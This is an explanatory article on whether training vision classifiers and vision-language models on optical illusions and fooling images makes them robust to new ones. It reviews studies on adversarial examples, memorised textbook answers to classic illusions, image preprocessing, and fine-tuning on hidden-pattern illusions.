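# Does training on known optical illusions make vision models robust to new ones?

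## What it means for a set of fooling images to shrink or shift

An optical illusion is an image that makes people misperceive one of its physical properties. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at the ends of one point outward and those at the ends of the other point inward. Computer vision models, which are programs that label, describe or measure images, also give wrong answers about certain pictures, only some of which also mislead people. An obvious fix is to train the model on such pictures labeled with the right answers. This might make the model harder to fool, or it might just move the errors to pictures that nobody has collected yet.

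In experiments so far, training on one kind of fooling image usually makes a model more reliable on new images of that kind. The benefit carries over to other kinds weakly and unpredictably, and a model that has passed its developers' tests can still fail when someone searches for errors in a different way. Direct evidence on human illusions is recent and fairly limited. Most of the evidence concerns artificial images that researchers have been building to cause errors for more than a decade.

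### The models and the images

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence score. A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and text and answers in text, so a user can ask it which of two lines is longer. Both are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes these values in small steps until the outputs match the right answers for a set of examples. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and it is the natural way to teach a VLM about illusions without building a new one.

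A fooling input is an image on which a model gives a wrong answer but measurement or a careful human viewer would give the right one. Classic illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure can be fooling inputs. The arrowheads on the figure's two lines are its inducing elements, the parts that cause the effect. The same lines without arrowheads form a control image, which shows how the model answers when nothing in the picture misleads.

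People do much better than models on hidden-pattern illusions. These pictures blend a letter, digit or shape into a scene, and the viewer can see it by squinting or stepping back. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of them, using an image generator to blend short texts such as "you" into realistic scenes. Their ten human participants read the hidden text in 99% of the scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, scored 3.3%, and the best of the six models in the study scored 5.2%.

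Other fooling inputs contain nothing to recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept the versions that raised a classifier's confidence in some label. The resulting pictures look like television static, but the classifier labelled them as familiar objects, such as a lion, with more than 99% confidence.

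An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda. They raised or lowered every pixel value by the same tiny amount, choosing whichever direction pushed the classifier further towards error. In the result, reprinted in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, the classifier's label changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, although a person can see no difference between the two images.

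### When an illusion counts as an error

The correct label for the panda image is undisputed, but the correct answer to a classic illusion depends on the question. "The top line" is wrong if the question is which line is longer, but right if the question is which line *looks* longer, because that is what people see.

Whether a question asks about the physical fact or the appearance makes a large difference in practice. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings of 25 classic illusions and their controls and asked two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, several differently worded questions about each. When asked about the physical fact, the models gave the illusion answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it could reason before answering. When the prompt stated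 the true answer and then asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusion answer in 71% to 89% of cases. Only illusion answers about the physical fact are errors, so by that measure the classic illusions barely fool these two models. A study that asked only about appearance would have reported the opposite.

Older work scored the same behaviour the opposite way. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether VLMs share human perception, so it counted the illusion answer as a match. Each model saw a picture of two identical objects without the illusion, then a version with it. Answering "same" and then "different" counted as humanlike, and answering "same" twice counted as no illusion. If a model answered "different" for the plain picture, the case was uninformative because the model could not compare the objects even without the illusion. Many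 answers were of this kind. A rising score on an illusion benchmark can therefore mean that a model has become more accurate or more humanlike, depending on how it is scored.

Models share some human illusions and lack others. In Watanabe's data, the models' answers demonstrably depended on the inducing elements for at most 16 of 25 illusions. For several of the rest, the models also gave the illusion answer to the control images, apparently because they recognised a famous figure. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten specialised motion networks on the Rotating Snakes, a still picture whose rings seem to turn. Most computed nothing resembling a rotation. One network modelled on the primate visual system partly reproduced the rotation for the grey and blue-yellow versions, but its output for the red-green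 version often turned the wrong way.

The motion aftereffect is the clearest case of an illusion that networks do not share with primates. After someone watches a pattern drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears shifted to the left. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) had 22 people watch drifting stripes, flashed a still object for a tenth of a second, and asked them to click where its centre had been. The clicks after leftward and rightward drift differed by 0.33 degrees of visual angle, although the picture was the same. The team also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that responds to objects, and estimated the object's position from the neural activity. That estimate moved by 0.84 degrees in the same direction as the human clicks. Most of the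 movement came after rightward drift, and the shift after leftward drift was not statistically significant.

In five image networks the corresponding shift was below 0.002 degrees, even after the researchers added a gradual weakening of responses copied from the monkey recordings. A video network called SlowFast reached 0.019 degrees. The image networks' result is unsurprising, since they process each picture independently of the one before. SlowFast's failure to match the primates is more interesting, because its input did include the moving stripes. By the definition of a fooling input, though, the stripes fool the primates and not the networks. A catalogue of human illusions is therefore a poor guide to what fools a model, because it includes pictures on which the model makes no error and omits some that do fool it, such as the panda.

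### A set that nobody can count

A model's fooling set is the set of all inputs that fool it, known and unknown. Whether retraining helps depends on whether it makes this set smaller, but nobody can measure the set's size directly.

One obstacle to counting fooling images is computational. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a network violates a stated requirement is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as counting every solution of a logical formula, when even finding one can be difficult. The paper's exact method needed more than three hours for a small network with two input numbers and had not finished after 24 hours with five. A faster method that only gives bounds on the count took five hours with ten inputs. The handwritten digits of MNIST, about the smallest images in common research use, have 784 pixels with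 256 possible shades each, which allows roughly 10<sup>1888</sup> different images. A count would also need the right answer for each image, which comes from a measurement or a human viewer.

Researchers instead search for fooling inputs using a procedure called an attack. An attack normally has a perturbation budget, which is the largest change it may make to a picture under a stated measure of distance. In the panda example, the budget was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Robust accuracy is the share of right answers on images that a stated attack has altered, and clean accuracy is the share on unaltered images.

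Such a rate depends on the search method as much as on the model. Nguyen and colleagues attacked the same classifier in two ways. When they mutated individual pixels, the classifier's median confidence across the thousand labels reached 21.6% after 20,000 generations. When they mutated a small formula that draws the whole picture, and so tends to produce symmetry and repetition, it reached 88.1% after only 5,000. Someone who had tried only pixel mutation would have thought this classifier fairly hard to fool.

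An attack's success rate measures how many pictures have a findable fooling image nearby, which is what a user of the model mostly cares about. It does not count the fooling images themselves. When an attack succeeds from 900 of 1,000 starting pictures, it has found at least one fooling image near each of the 900. If retraining removed all but one of the fooling images around each picture, the set would be far smaller, but a good enough search would still succeed 900 times.

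### Three outcomes and three tests

Retraining can have three results. The fooling set may *shrink*, so that fewer inputs fool the model. It may *shift*, so that the old inputs no longer fool the model but different ones do. Or retraining may *mask* the set, so that the fooling inputs still exist but the usual search no longer finds them.

To tell these apart, a researcher can test the retrained model on the old fooling images, repeat the original kind of search against it from scratch, and then try a different kind of search. Suppose, for example, that a developer has collected 1,000 images that fool a model, using a search that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts. The developer then retrains the model on those images and tests it again.

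| Invented figures | Old images that still fool the model | Fresh search of the same kind | Different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | not yet tried |
| Shift | 50 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 | not needed |
| Shrink | 50 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | must be low too |
| Mask | 50 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |

In every case, training removes 950 of the 1,000 errors on the old images. This shows only that the model has learned its training examples.

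The fresh search shows that the set has shifted. The fall from 900 to 870 is not far above what chance alone could produce, so an attacker who starts over is about as well off as before. Retraining may have created new weaknesses, or the original model may have had so many that removing 950 made little difference. Which explanation is right matters little for the safety of the retrained model, but running the newly found images through the original model would help to decide, since any that fool both versions must have been there before retraining.

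A fall to 300 looks like shrinkage, but so does the fall to 100 in the masked case, and a developer who ran only the fresh search would rank the masked model first. The different search reveals the masking, but it has to look for the same images in another way, under the same perturbation budget. If it can also make larger changes, or changes of another type, then its 850 successes could simply mean that the training never covered those images, and the set within the original budget could still have shrunk.

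Masking happened with defensive distillation, a method of training networks to resist adversarial examples. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, on networks with the defence and without it. Researchers have since come to expect defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Even if those attacks fail, the evidence of robustness is provisional, because a better search might still find fooling inputs.

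### New drawings and new illusions

Human illusions raise the same problem in a milder form, since a developer can make new Müller-Lyer figures without an attack. They can redraw the figure in other colours, sizes and orientations, train on half of the drawings and test on the rest. This is a weak test even though its images are new, because they show the same illusion as the training images.

Machine learning has traditionally assumed that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution (Goodfellow, 2018, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*). Redrawn figures fit that assumption very well, so a model can succeed on them with any rule that works for the distribution, even a bad one. A model that answers "same" whenever two lines have arrowheads at their ends would be right about every new Müller-Lyer illusion without comparing lengths. It would be wrong when lines with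 arrowheads differ in length, and its rule wouldn't apply to illusions without arrowheads. Zhang and colleagues made 100 pictures by editing 16 originals in ways that preserve the illusion. They used the pictures only for testing, but if someone had trained a model on a random half, most of the test pictures would have had a close variant in the training set.

A new kind of illusion is a harder test because the surface rule no longer applies. There is also little reason to expect two illusions that seem related to people to affect a model in the same way. The Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures are both illusions of length; in the Ponzo, converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Watanabe asked Sonnet, with reasoning allowed, how the pictures looked. When Sonnet's answer named a side, it matched the illusion every time for the Müller-Lyer figure but only about half the time, which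 is chance, for the Ponzo figure.

An illusion can be more or less new to a model. After training on Müller-Lyer figures, a developer could test on fresh drawings of the same figure, on the Ponzo figure, on an illusion of brightness, or on words hidden in landscapes, and a memorised rule would help less at each step. Adversarial examples also differ in how new they are. Attacks that alter images in the same way, such as by making small changes to every pixel, form an attack family, and training a model against one may help it resist others in the family. An unseen attack comes from a family that training never used, such as one that rotates the picture or covers part of it with a patch.

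## Famous illusions that models have already seen in training

Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from a large part of the public web, where the Müller-Lyer figure and other classic illusions appear many times, usually next to a sentence explaining that the two lines are equal. These models have therefore already had a sort of training on known illusions, although nobody chose the pictures for that purpose, the way researchers do when they fine-tune a model on an illusion dataset. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed six classic illusions to five leading VLMs of the time, and every model could name each illusion, state the question that usually goes with it and give the textbook answer.

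A model can give the textbook answer to an illusion such as Müller-Lyer, that the two lines are equal in length, either by comparing the lines or by recognising the figure and repeating what people write about it. The two methods give different answers when someone alters the picture so that the textbook answer is false, for example by putting the arrowheads on lines of different length. Only a model that compares the lines will then change its answer.

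### Pictures that only look like illusions

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on look-alikes of ten illusions, one for each. A look-alike resembles the illusion, but people see it correctly. One has arrowheads on lines of plainly different length. Another replaces the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, with an ordinary duck. The three leading models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro) reported most of the look-alikes as illusions. They also reported illusions in some of the control images, which were included to check that the models could answer simple questions about lines and colours. The five weaker models showed no clear pattern, and many of them failed the controls.

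Ullman then put the phrase "In the following visual illusion" before each question, and the three leading models called all or nearly all of the look-alikes illusions. This result is weaker evidence than the first, because the phrase is false for a look-alike and a model might just be repeating the user's claim. Ten look-alikes is also a very small sample. Ullman wanted to show that the error exists and did not try to measure how common it is.

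Vo and colleagues ran a larger test, with 396 images of their six illusions. Half were originals and half were altered so that the right answer reversed. The five models were right 50.87% of the time overall but only 23.74% of the time on the altered half, which implies about 78% on the originals. They mostly gave the textbook answer to both halves, so the overall figure alone would make them look as if they were guessing.

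Models make the same error on images that are not illusions. Vo and colleagues added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to photographs of dogs and pumas, then asked models to count the stripes and legs. Across seven kinds of picture, including the illusions, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of the answers matched the familiar number. Accuracy on the animals was 2.12%. A simple classifier that used only the signals from the models' image-processing parts was 95% accurate on the leg-counting task. The information was therefore inside the models but not reflected in their answers, so a failure to detect the extra leg does not explain the wrong counts very well.

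Vo and colleagues also tried a minimal form of training, putting a few altered pictures with their correct answers into the prompt, but it didn't help. Some of the models that reason before answering instead generated text that cast doubt on whether the examples were valid.

### Inverting the illusion

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough test of this kind, VI-Probe, which was built from 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation and run on 15 models. For each original illusion, Sun and colleagues drew inverted versions in which the property being asked about really has changed. In the original Ebbinghaus figure, for example, two equal discs look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. In the inverted versions, the discs do differ in size. Sun and colleagues also made controls by removing the inducing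 elements, in this case the surrounding circles, from both kinds of picture, which left only two equal discs in one control and two unequal discs in the other.

Each question came in two opposite forms, such as whether the discs are the same size and whether they are different sizes. A model got credit for an image only if it answered both correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always answering "yes" would score zero.

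GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the inverted ones. Its score on the controls fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, which means that it often missed a real difference even when nothing in the picture was misleading. Part of its failure on the inverted illusions must therefore come from ordinary difficulty seeing small differences.

To separate this part from the effect of the illusion, Sun and colleagues divide one drop by the other. They call the result the illusion multiplier, R:

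R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on inverted illusions| ÷ |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on inverted controls|

For GPT-5 this gives (91.72 − 4.45) ÷ (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 ÷ 44.31 = 1.97. (The full formula adds 0.001 to the denominator to avoid division by zero, which makes no difference here.) GPT-5 lost about twice as much accuracy when the picture was inverted with the inducing elements present as it did with them absent. Sun and colleagues read a value well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides what is in the image.

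| Model | Original illusions | Inverted illusions | Original controls | Inverted controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

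The four accuracies are more informative than the ratio R, because a low R does not necessarily mean that a model resists illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the lowest R in the table because its accuracy on the original illusions was already so low that it could not fall much further. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the inverted illusions than on the originals, but R does not show the direction of the change.

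These results also bear on whether exposure to famous illusions reduces the number of images that fool a model or changes which images do. GPT-5-Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, scored 46.21% on the originals and 47.41% on the inverted versions. GPT-5 answered far more of the originals correctly but lost nearly all of that advantage on the inverted versions. If the two kinds of picture count equally, GPT-5 averages 48.09% and Nano 46.81%. A program that always gave the textbook answer without looking at the image would average 50%. Yet GPT-5 was much better than Nano at comparing plain shapes, averaging 74.40% on the controls against Nano's 61.00%.

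This is consistent with a shift, but the comparison can't prove one, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano differ in many ways besides how well they remember illusions. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical GPT-5 on web data without the illusions.

Sun and colleagues also varied the strength of the inversion over ten levels. GPT-5 stayed at or below about 5% throughout, and many models kept giving the old answer well past the level at which human observers reliably noticed the change. The rest of this experiment is harder to interpret, because accuracy on the controls usually fell as the strength rose, even though a stronger change should be easier to see.

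### Recall in some models, weak vision in others

The most direct evidence of recall comes from pictures with nothing to compare. Sun and colleagues removed the lines from the Müller-Lyer figure, leaving only the arrowheads, and asked whether the two lines were equal. All the OpenAI and Google models tested gave the textbook answer, "equal", every time. The required format allowed only yes or no as a final answer, so a model had no proper way to indicate that the lines were missing. Even so, a model that was comparing lengths in the image would be unlikely to answer "equal" so consistently. GPT-5 also gave the textbook answer for the Ebbinghaus figure after the discs were removed.

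The Claude and Qwen models behaved differently. None of them repeated the textbook answer for the Ebbinghaus figure without its discs, though most did for the Müller-Lyer figure without its lines. For Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, R was about 1, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a competition between memory and vision in which neither dominates. They attribute the Qwen models' errors mainly to weak vision, since these models also did badly on the inverted controls. These categories simplify the data somewhat, but the differences between families are real and affect which remedy might work. Better training pictures might help a model that detects a difference but ignores it, while a model that can't detect a small difference in length needs a different remedy.

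A model can succeed on one illusion and fail on another. The large model Qwen3-VL-235B was right about 99% of the inverted Müller-Lyer figures and none of the inverted Ebbinghaus figures. But it was right about only 32% of the inverted Müller-Lyer controls, which show the same unequal lines without arrowheads, so it wasn't simply comparing lengths when the arrowheads were present.

If a model sees the picture but relies on memory, telling it to disregard its memory might correct its answers. Sun and colleagues tested this on the size illusions with an instruction to set aside prior knowledge and judge only from the image. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on the inverted figures but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals.

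Sun and colleagues take the 65.95% as proof that GPT-5 can see the differences once something suppresses its memory, which seems too generous. With the instruction, GPT-5 failed on 86% of the figures in which the two shapes were equal, so it was apparently answering "different" to most illusions whether or not there was a difference. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of figure fell from about 50% to 40%. The instruction changed how GPT-5 answers illusions, which moved the errors from the inverted figures to the originals. GPT-5 still got every original control right, so it wasn't answering "different" to everything. Retraining that only taught a model to avoid the textbook answer could move the errors in the same way, and a developer who tested only on inverted figures would see a large improvement.

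Visual aids had a milder version of this effect. Sun and colleagues drew alignment marks or measuring grids over the pictures, which should make comparison easier. Accuracy rose on the originals for 13 of the 15 models and fell on the inverted figures for 13 of the 15. However, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models improved on both kinds of figure when they received the written instruction, apparently because they had memorised less that could interfere.

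### Why the web would teach this rule

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, blame unbalanced training data. Nearly every picture on the web that looks like the Ebbinghaus figure has equal central discs, because hardly anyone publishes a version with unequal ones. A model that learns to answer "equal" whenever it sees the figure will therefore be right almost every time during training without comparing the discs, just as it might learn to answer "same" whenever two lines have arrowheads.

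Wang and Wang offer this as a hypothesis and did not count the pictures in a training set. It fits the models' lopsided errors. When given VI-Probe images without any help, the models were nearly perfect on the genuine illusions and well below chance on the altered ones. Wang and Wang doubt that the models inherited human perceptual weaknesses from human writing, because people can be fooled in both directions and the models erred in only one.

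Wang and Wang's other observation makes weak vision a less likely explanation, at least for some figures. They gave VLMs from Google's Gemini Flash series tools for drawing on an image and cropping it. In the Hering illusion, a fan of spokes behind straight lines makes them look bowed. The model had to draw a straight reference line beside the line it was judging and compare the two. It usually put the reference line in the right place, but it often reported that the other line was straight even when that line visibly curved away from the reference. Wang and Wang base this on reading transcripts and don't report how often it happened.

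If they are right about the cause, the natural remedy is to add altered figures to the training data. Wang and Wang recommend this, as do Sun and colleagues. With a balanced dataset, the shortcut would no longer reliably give correct answers in training, but the model might learn another shortcut that works on the particular alterations in the dataset.

### A high score without training

Wang and Wang did their work for the 2026 DataCV challenge, a competition at the computer vision conference CVPR. One of its tasks used VI-Probe images and forbade training the model. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came second in that task, with 90.48% on 630 images, less than half a point behind the winner. The team changed the images and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 unmodified.

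The program first searches the question for keywords, such as "length" or "parallel", to decide which of seven types of illusion the picture shows, then edits the picture according to its type. For an Ebbinghaus figure, it cuts out the two discs, discards the circles around them, and lays a mirror image of one disc over the other, so that any difference in size shows up as a ring. For the Poggendorff figure, in which a bar hides the middle of a slanted line, it draws a dashed extension of the line across the bar. The model then receives the edited picture with a prompt written for that type of illusion, and the majority of five answers counts as the final answer.

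The 90.48% is the average of 98.57% on original illusions and 82.38% on altered ones, so the familiar imbalance remained, though it was much smaller. Without any treatment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% on a small sample of the test images. Four worked examples in the prompt raised this only to 66.67%, which agrees with Vo and colleagues' findings. The sample seems to have been easier than the full test, since an early version of the program scored 77.77% on the sample and 56.67% on the full set.

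The result suggests that the model can use what is in the picture once the picture no longer resembles a famous illusion. The evidence is confounded, though, because many of the treatments also make the difference easier to see. The treatment for the Müller-Lyer figure pushes the model towards the textbook answer, because Zha and colleagues left the image unchanged and told it to answer "not equal" only when the difference was dramatic.

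The set of images that fool Claude Opus 4.6 did not change. Instead, a program altered certain images before they reached the model. That may be enough for a product that handles the same seven types of question every day. For illusions outside those types, the program uses only general aids such as a grid and more contrast. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-made treatments limit how far the method extends to unseen illusions. General image enhancement, without illusion-specific treatment, scored 74.51% on the small sample.

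### What newer models do

GPT-5 and its contemporaries are no longer the best models available, and newer ones look much better on classic illusions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, almost never gave the illusion answer when Watanabe asked about the physical fact. That question was one of eight levels of instruction in what Watanabe calls an instruction ladder. Watanabe tested Sonnet and Claude Haiku 5.5 on each drawing, with reasoning on and off, and asked for an answer 16 times in each of three wordings at every level, which produced 460,800 answers.

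The prompt on the lowest rung of the ladder makes a false claim, such as that the bottom line is slightly longer, and then asks which line looks longer. The second rung asks the question without the claim, the third adds a warning not to be fooled, and the fourth asks about the physical fact instead. The upper four rungs ask about appearance again, after telling the model that the picture is an illusion, then its type, its name and the true answer. The warning made answers that matched the illusion less common on questions about appearance, but the extra information on the upper four rungs did not.

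The models also gave the illusion answer for the control images of five figures, most clearly the Kanizsa triangle. In this illusion, three discs have notches that face inward, so people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which destroys the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases. The same happened with the Fraser spiral, a set of circles that looks like a spiral, and with the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, two still images that seem to move. For the fifth figure, the Rotating Snakes, both models said that a control image was turning. When Sonnet could reason, it named the direction people would see in the real illusion, while Haiku always named the same direction, whichever way the illusion ran.

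Watanabe's drawings can't establish that Sonnet 5.5 measures the lines when someone asks for the physical fact. The "reversed" drawings in the study swap the arrowheads between the lines but leave the lines equal, so they are quite different from the inverted figures in VI-Probe. For every illusion that involved a comparison, original or reversed, the right physical answer was "same". A model could get all of them right by recognising an illusion, noticing the word "actually" in the question, and answering "same".

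Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control images, which lacked the inducing elements. Sonnet picked the larger side in 99% to 100% of those cases, so it can see a 10% difference between two plain lines. GPT-5 also saw many of the differences in VI-Probe's controls, but it missed nearly all of them when the inducing elements were put back. A Müller-Lyer figure whose lines really differ by 10% would be the decisive test. Anyone could make one with the drawing program Watanabe has released, which has adjustable settings.

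Some evidence points to more than simple recall. Watanabe's drawings were new, and when the arrowheads changed places, Sonnet's answers about which line looked longer changed with them. So the model was at least responding to the arrangement of the figure. It could still have been applying a learned description, such as "the line with outward-pointing fins looks longer", and Watanabe says this can't be distinguished from perception using the data.

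Results on close variants of easy questions give another reason not to generalise from Sonnet's near-perfect score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four similar questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half of the groups are about images. The researchers wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one model from a panel of slightly older ones had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the measure was how often a model would get all four questions in a group right, four times each.

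Some fall is inevitable, because one wrong answer in 16 attempts fails the group. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would complete only about 61% of the groups. But the models' errors cluster on particular questions. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers and the other three together for only 11, although the researchers had checked that all four involved the same task. Memorising the original question can't explain such a gap between near-identical variants, because all four were new to the models.

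Sonnet 5.5 was also tested on this exam. On the vision groups, it got all 16 attempts right only 55.7% of the time, compared with 90.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic groups, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision groups.

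Kelly and colleagues also had another model sort the wrong answers by cause. In 8% of them, the tested model had answered the familiar version of a question, or accepted a false premise, instead of noticing the changed detail. Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73%. The exam contains few famous pictures, so it probably understates how much recall matters for illusions. Still, the results suggest that training current models on altered illusions would address only a small part of their errors on simple images.

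## Fine-tuning vision-language models on illusion images

Developers can fine-tune a model on a collection of illusions made for the purpose instead of relying on those already on the web. Several groups have done this, mostly with hidden-pattern illusions, because an image generator can produce thousands of them with known answers. Some of the retrained models became very good at the illusions they had trained on. Only one of these experiments also tested a model on hidden patterns of another kind, where it hardly improved.

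### Training on hidden characters

Tu and colleagues report that experiment in an appendix. Their collection of hidden-pattern illusions, IlluChar, contains digits, English letters and common Chinese characters hidden in realistic scenes or textures. About 30% of the pictures use realistic scenes, and the rest use textures such as stripes, dots or random noise. In one texture, tiny "@" and "&" signs form the hidden character, and other symbols surround it.

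Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B on about 2,500 of these pictures and kept about 1,100 for testing. They also tested it on pictures from other collections with hidden animals, clothing, handwritten digits and harmful images such as hate symbols.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Characters (the trained kind) | Animals | Clothes | Handwritten digits | Harmful images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
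| Original model | 11.6% | 33.5% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 22.9% | 31.5% | 12.0% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Original model with blurred copies | 77.9% | 92.5% | 48.0% | 90.5% | 25.0% |

Fine-tuning doubled the model's accuracy on hidden characters and changed little else. The scores for animals, clothes and digits are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 pictures per category. If so, the fine-tuned model correctly identified four fewer animals, seven more items of clothing and three more digits, and chance could easily produce differences of that size.

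The result for digits is the most surprising, because IlluChar also contains hidden digits. The model only had to recognise the same ten digits in handwriting and in different pictures.

### What blurring achieved

The last row of the table shows the original model, without any retraining, when a short program gave it blurred and shrunken copies of each picture as well. The program treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that cross the picture a few times to fine ones that repeat every few pixels. Leaves and roof tiles need fine waves, but broad waves are enough to show a large letter. The program finds the waves with a Fourier transform, the standard calculation for this, and keeps only those for which

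√(u² + v²) ≤ λ × (half the picture's shorter side)

Here u and v are how many times the wave repeats across and down the picture, and λ sets the strength of the blur. This is a low-pass filter, which lets only low frequencies through. Tu and colleagues use λ values of 0.012, about 0.024 and 0.05. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, these keep waves that repeat at most 6, 12 and 25 times, respectively.

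The program then shrinks the three copies to 10%, 20% and 40% of their original width and puts each one in the middle of a white canvas. The model receives all three along with the original picture and a note in the prompt that they are views of the same image.

Blurring an image imitates squinting at it, and shrinking it imitates stepping back. All ten human participants squinted and stepped back without being told to. When Tu and colleagues showed them each picture for only one second, which left little time to do either, their accuracy fell to 60%.

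The program makes several copies because hidden characters vary in size. With the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the most blurred copy alone gave 76.1% accuracy on large characters but 47.0% on small ones. The least blurred copy gave 15.1% on large characters and 88.0% on small ones.

Tu and colleagues chose the blur strength using hidden characters, but the same settings also worked for animals, clothes and digits. This suggests that the model fails on all of them because fine detail in the background interferes with its recognition of the broad shape. Measurements on an image encoder, the part of a VLM that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model, support this. On plain pictures of characters, nearly all of the regions that the encoder weighted most heavily lay on the character. On the illusions the share was 59.6%, and blurring and shrinking raised it to 88.3%.

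The model's accuracy on animals didn't rise, as it should have if fine-tuning had taught the model to use broad shapes in an unprocessed picture. The model must therefore have learned something narrower. The filter's success doesn't show how much a better training run could achieve, because the filter changes the picture rather than the model, as did the edits that Zha and colleagues made to classic illusions.

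### Why one failed run proves little

Tu and colleagues conclude that additional training alone can't reliably produce improvements like those from the filter. Their experiment is too small to support this. The retrained model still misread 77% of the characters in the test set, so it had learned little that could carry over to another task.

The training was also light. It went through the 2,500 pictures twice in batches of eight, for about 625 updates. It used LoRA, which freezes the model's original values and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 0.00001, and rates ten times higher are common with LoRA. Tu and colleagues report only this run, so it is unknown whether a longer or stronger one would have done better.

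The test on other collections also changed both what was hidden and the background. Most of the training pictures had textured backgrounds, whereas the animals, clothes and digits were all hidden in realistic scenes. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-4B read 15.4% of the characters in textures and only 4.1% of those in scenes. Most of the improvement may have come from the textured pictures, though Tu and colleagues don't give separate figures. If so, the failure on hidden animals could be due as much to the change of background as to the change from letters to animals.

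The evidence that this training doesn't transfer would be much stronger if a retrained model could read 90% of hidden characters but still missed the animals.

### Models that did learn the illusions

Some models have reached about 90% accuracy on the kind of illusion they trained on. In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) created the image collections of hidden animals, clothes and digits that Tu and colleagues later used. Each collection has ten categories plus a "no illusion" category for scenes with nothing hidden in them, so random guessing would score about 9%. Rostamkhani and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each collection, with 3,300 to 3,960 training images.

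Three of the four (CLIP, BLIP and BLIP-2) are older models that link pictures with text. CLIP, for example, scores how well a picture matches each of several short texts, and many newer VLMs use the same type of image encoder. The fourth, LLaVA, is a VLM that answers questions in text. It was too large for the available hardware, so Rostamkhani and colleagues trained it with LoRA.

| Accuracy on hidden patterns, before → after fine-tuning | Digits | Clothes | Animals |
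|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 15.3% → 91.8% | 13.9% → 83.9% | 42.6% → 94.4% |
| BLIP | 14.4% → 20.4% | 11.8% → 57.7% | 31.9% → 94.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 15.7% → 55.5% | 11.7% → 42.0% | 32.6% → 67.6% |
| LLaVA (LoRA) | 9.0% → 40.1% | 9.0% → 12.8% | 13.9% → 32.7% |
| People, for comparison | 96.7% | 74.6% | 93.0% |

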